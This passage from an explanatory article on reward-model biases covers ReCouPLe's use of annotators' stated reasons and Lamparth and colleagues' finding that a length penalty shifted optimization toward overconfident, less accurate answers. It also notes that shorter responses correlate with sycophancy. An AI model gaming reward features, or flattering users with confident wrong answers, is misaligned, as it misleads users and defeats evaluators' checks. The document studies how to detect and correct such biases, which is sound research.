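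In one experiment, a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for the picking task, the larger cube was always red, so the preferences fitted "choose red" as well as "choose large". Each preference came with the reason "the cube is larger". A language model turns this reason into a list of numbers, ψ, and the reward model represents the robot's movement as another list, φ. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason,

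( φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖² ) · ψ

and a remainder. Training makes the first part explain the preference. In the stricter of two versions, it also keeps the remainder's contribution to the reward about equal for the two movements.

Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. In the picking task, a reward model trained without reasons on both picking and placing chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 82% for ReCouPLe. ReCouPLe still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. With camera images as input, where colour is harder to ignore, accuracy in the picking task was 17% without reasons and 71% with them.

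In the cube experiment, a program generated both the preferences and the reasons, so every reason was correct. People's explanations are less reliable, as with the shoppers choosing stockings and the annotators in Wu's experiment. For text, stated reasons are probably more useful for deciding which features to edit. If annotators often say they chose a response because it sounded confident, the developer can vary how confident the responses sound and see whether the annotators' choices change.

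### When removing one bias strengthens another

Even if a developer removes the effect of length from a reward model, training will still push the policy towards anything else that raises the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one bias can therefore shift optimization pressure to another feature. This is the most serious objection to isolating one feature at a time.

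To demonstrate it, they trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. They did four training runs at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
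| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and quiz accuracy at their original levels, which shows that the penalty caused the decline. It is less certain why. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score unhedged answers as confident. But shorter answers may also leave the model less room to work out a fact. The experiment used a penalty rather than edited pairs, but the argument applies to any method that reduces a reward model's reliance on one feature.

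Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a fixed set of test responses may not reveal this failure. They construct four cases with the same test data, the same reward model before and after correction, and the same true rewards. Only the starting policy differs. After training, one case is a clean success, one improves the true reward but shifts another bias, one shifts another bias without improving the true reward, and one overcorrects. Every score computed from the test responses is identical in all four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true rewards. To tell the cases apart, the evaluator has to measure the true reward and other features of what the trained policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction methods, and none of the papers reported enough to do this.

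A design that varies several features together could detect some of these shifts. Suppose a developer chooses length, confidence, list formatting and agreement with the user, and has a model write all 16 combinations for each prompt. Each annotator compares two versions drawn at random. Each feature differs in half of the pairs, so 5,000 labels give 2,500 comparisons per feature, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Four separate experiments with the same precision would need 10,000 labels. The joint design can also show whether people dislike confidence more when the answer is short, which no single-feature experiment can. By RATE's logic, every version should pass through the rewriter, including the plainest one.

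Existing evidence can help in choosing features. Lamparth et al. examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so correcting for length could plausibly encourage sycophancy. He et al. search for features that nobody has listed. They use a language model, called the explainer, to propose a feature that might account for the gap in reward between two responses. They count the feature as confirmed if adding it to the lower-scoring response raises the score and removing it from the higher-scoring one lowers it. For one reward model, training on the results of these tests raised the share of confirmed proposals from 32% to 48%.

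The developer would still need to train a policy on the new labels, measure all four features in its responses, and have people judge some of those responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the check with at least two different starting policies. If confidence has risen, the next round of edited pairs can start from the new policy's responses, where short, confident, wrong answers are now more common. Even if the check finds no problem, training may have shifted to a feature that nobody measured.
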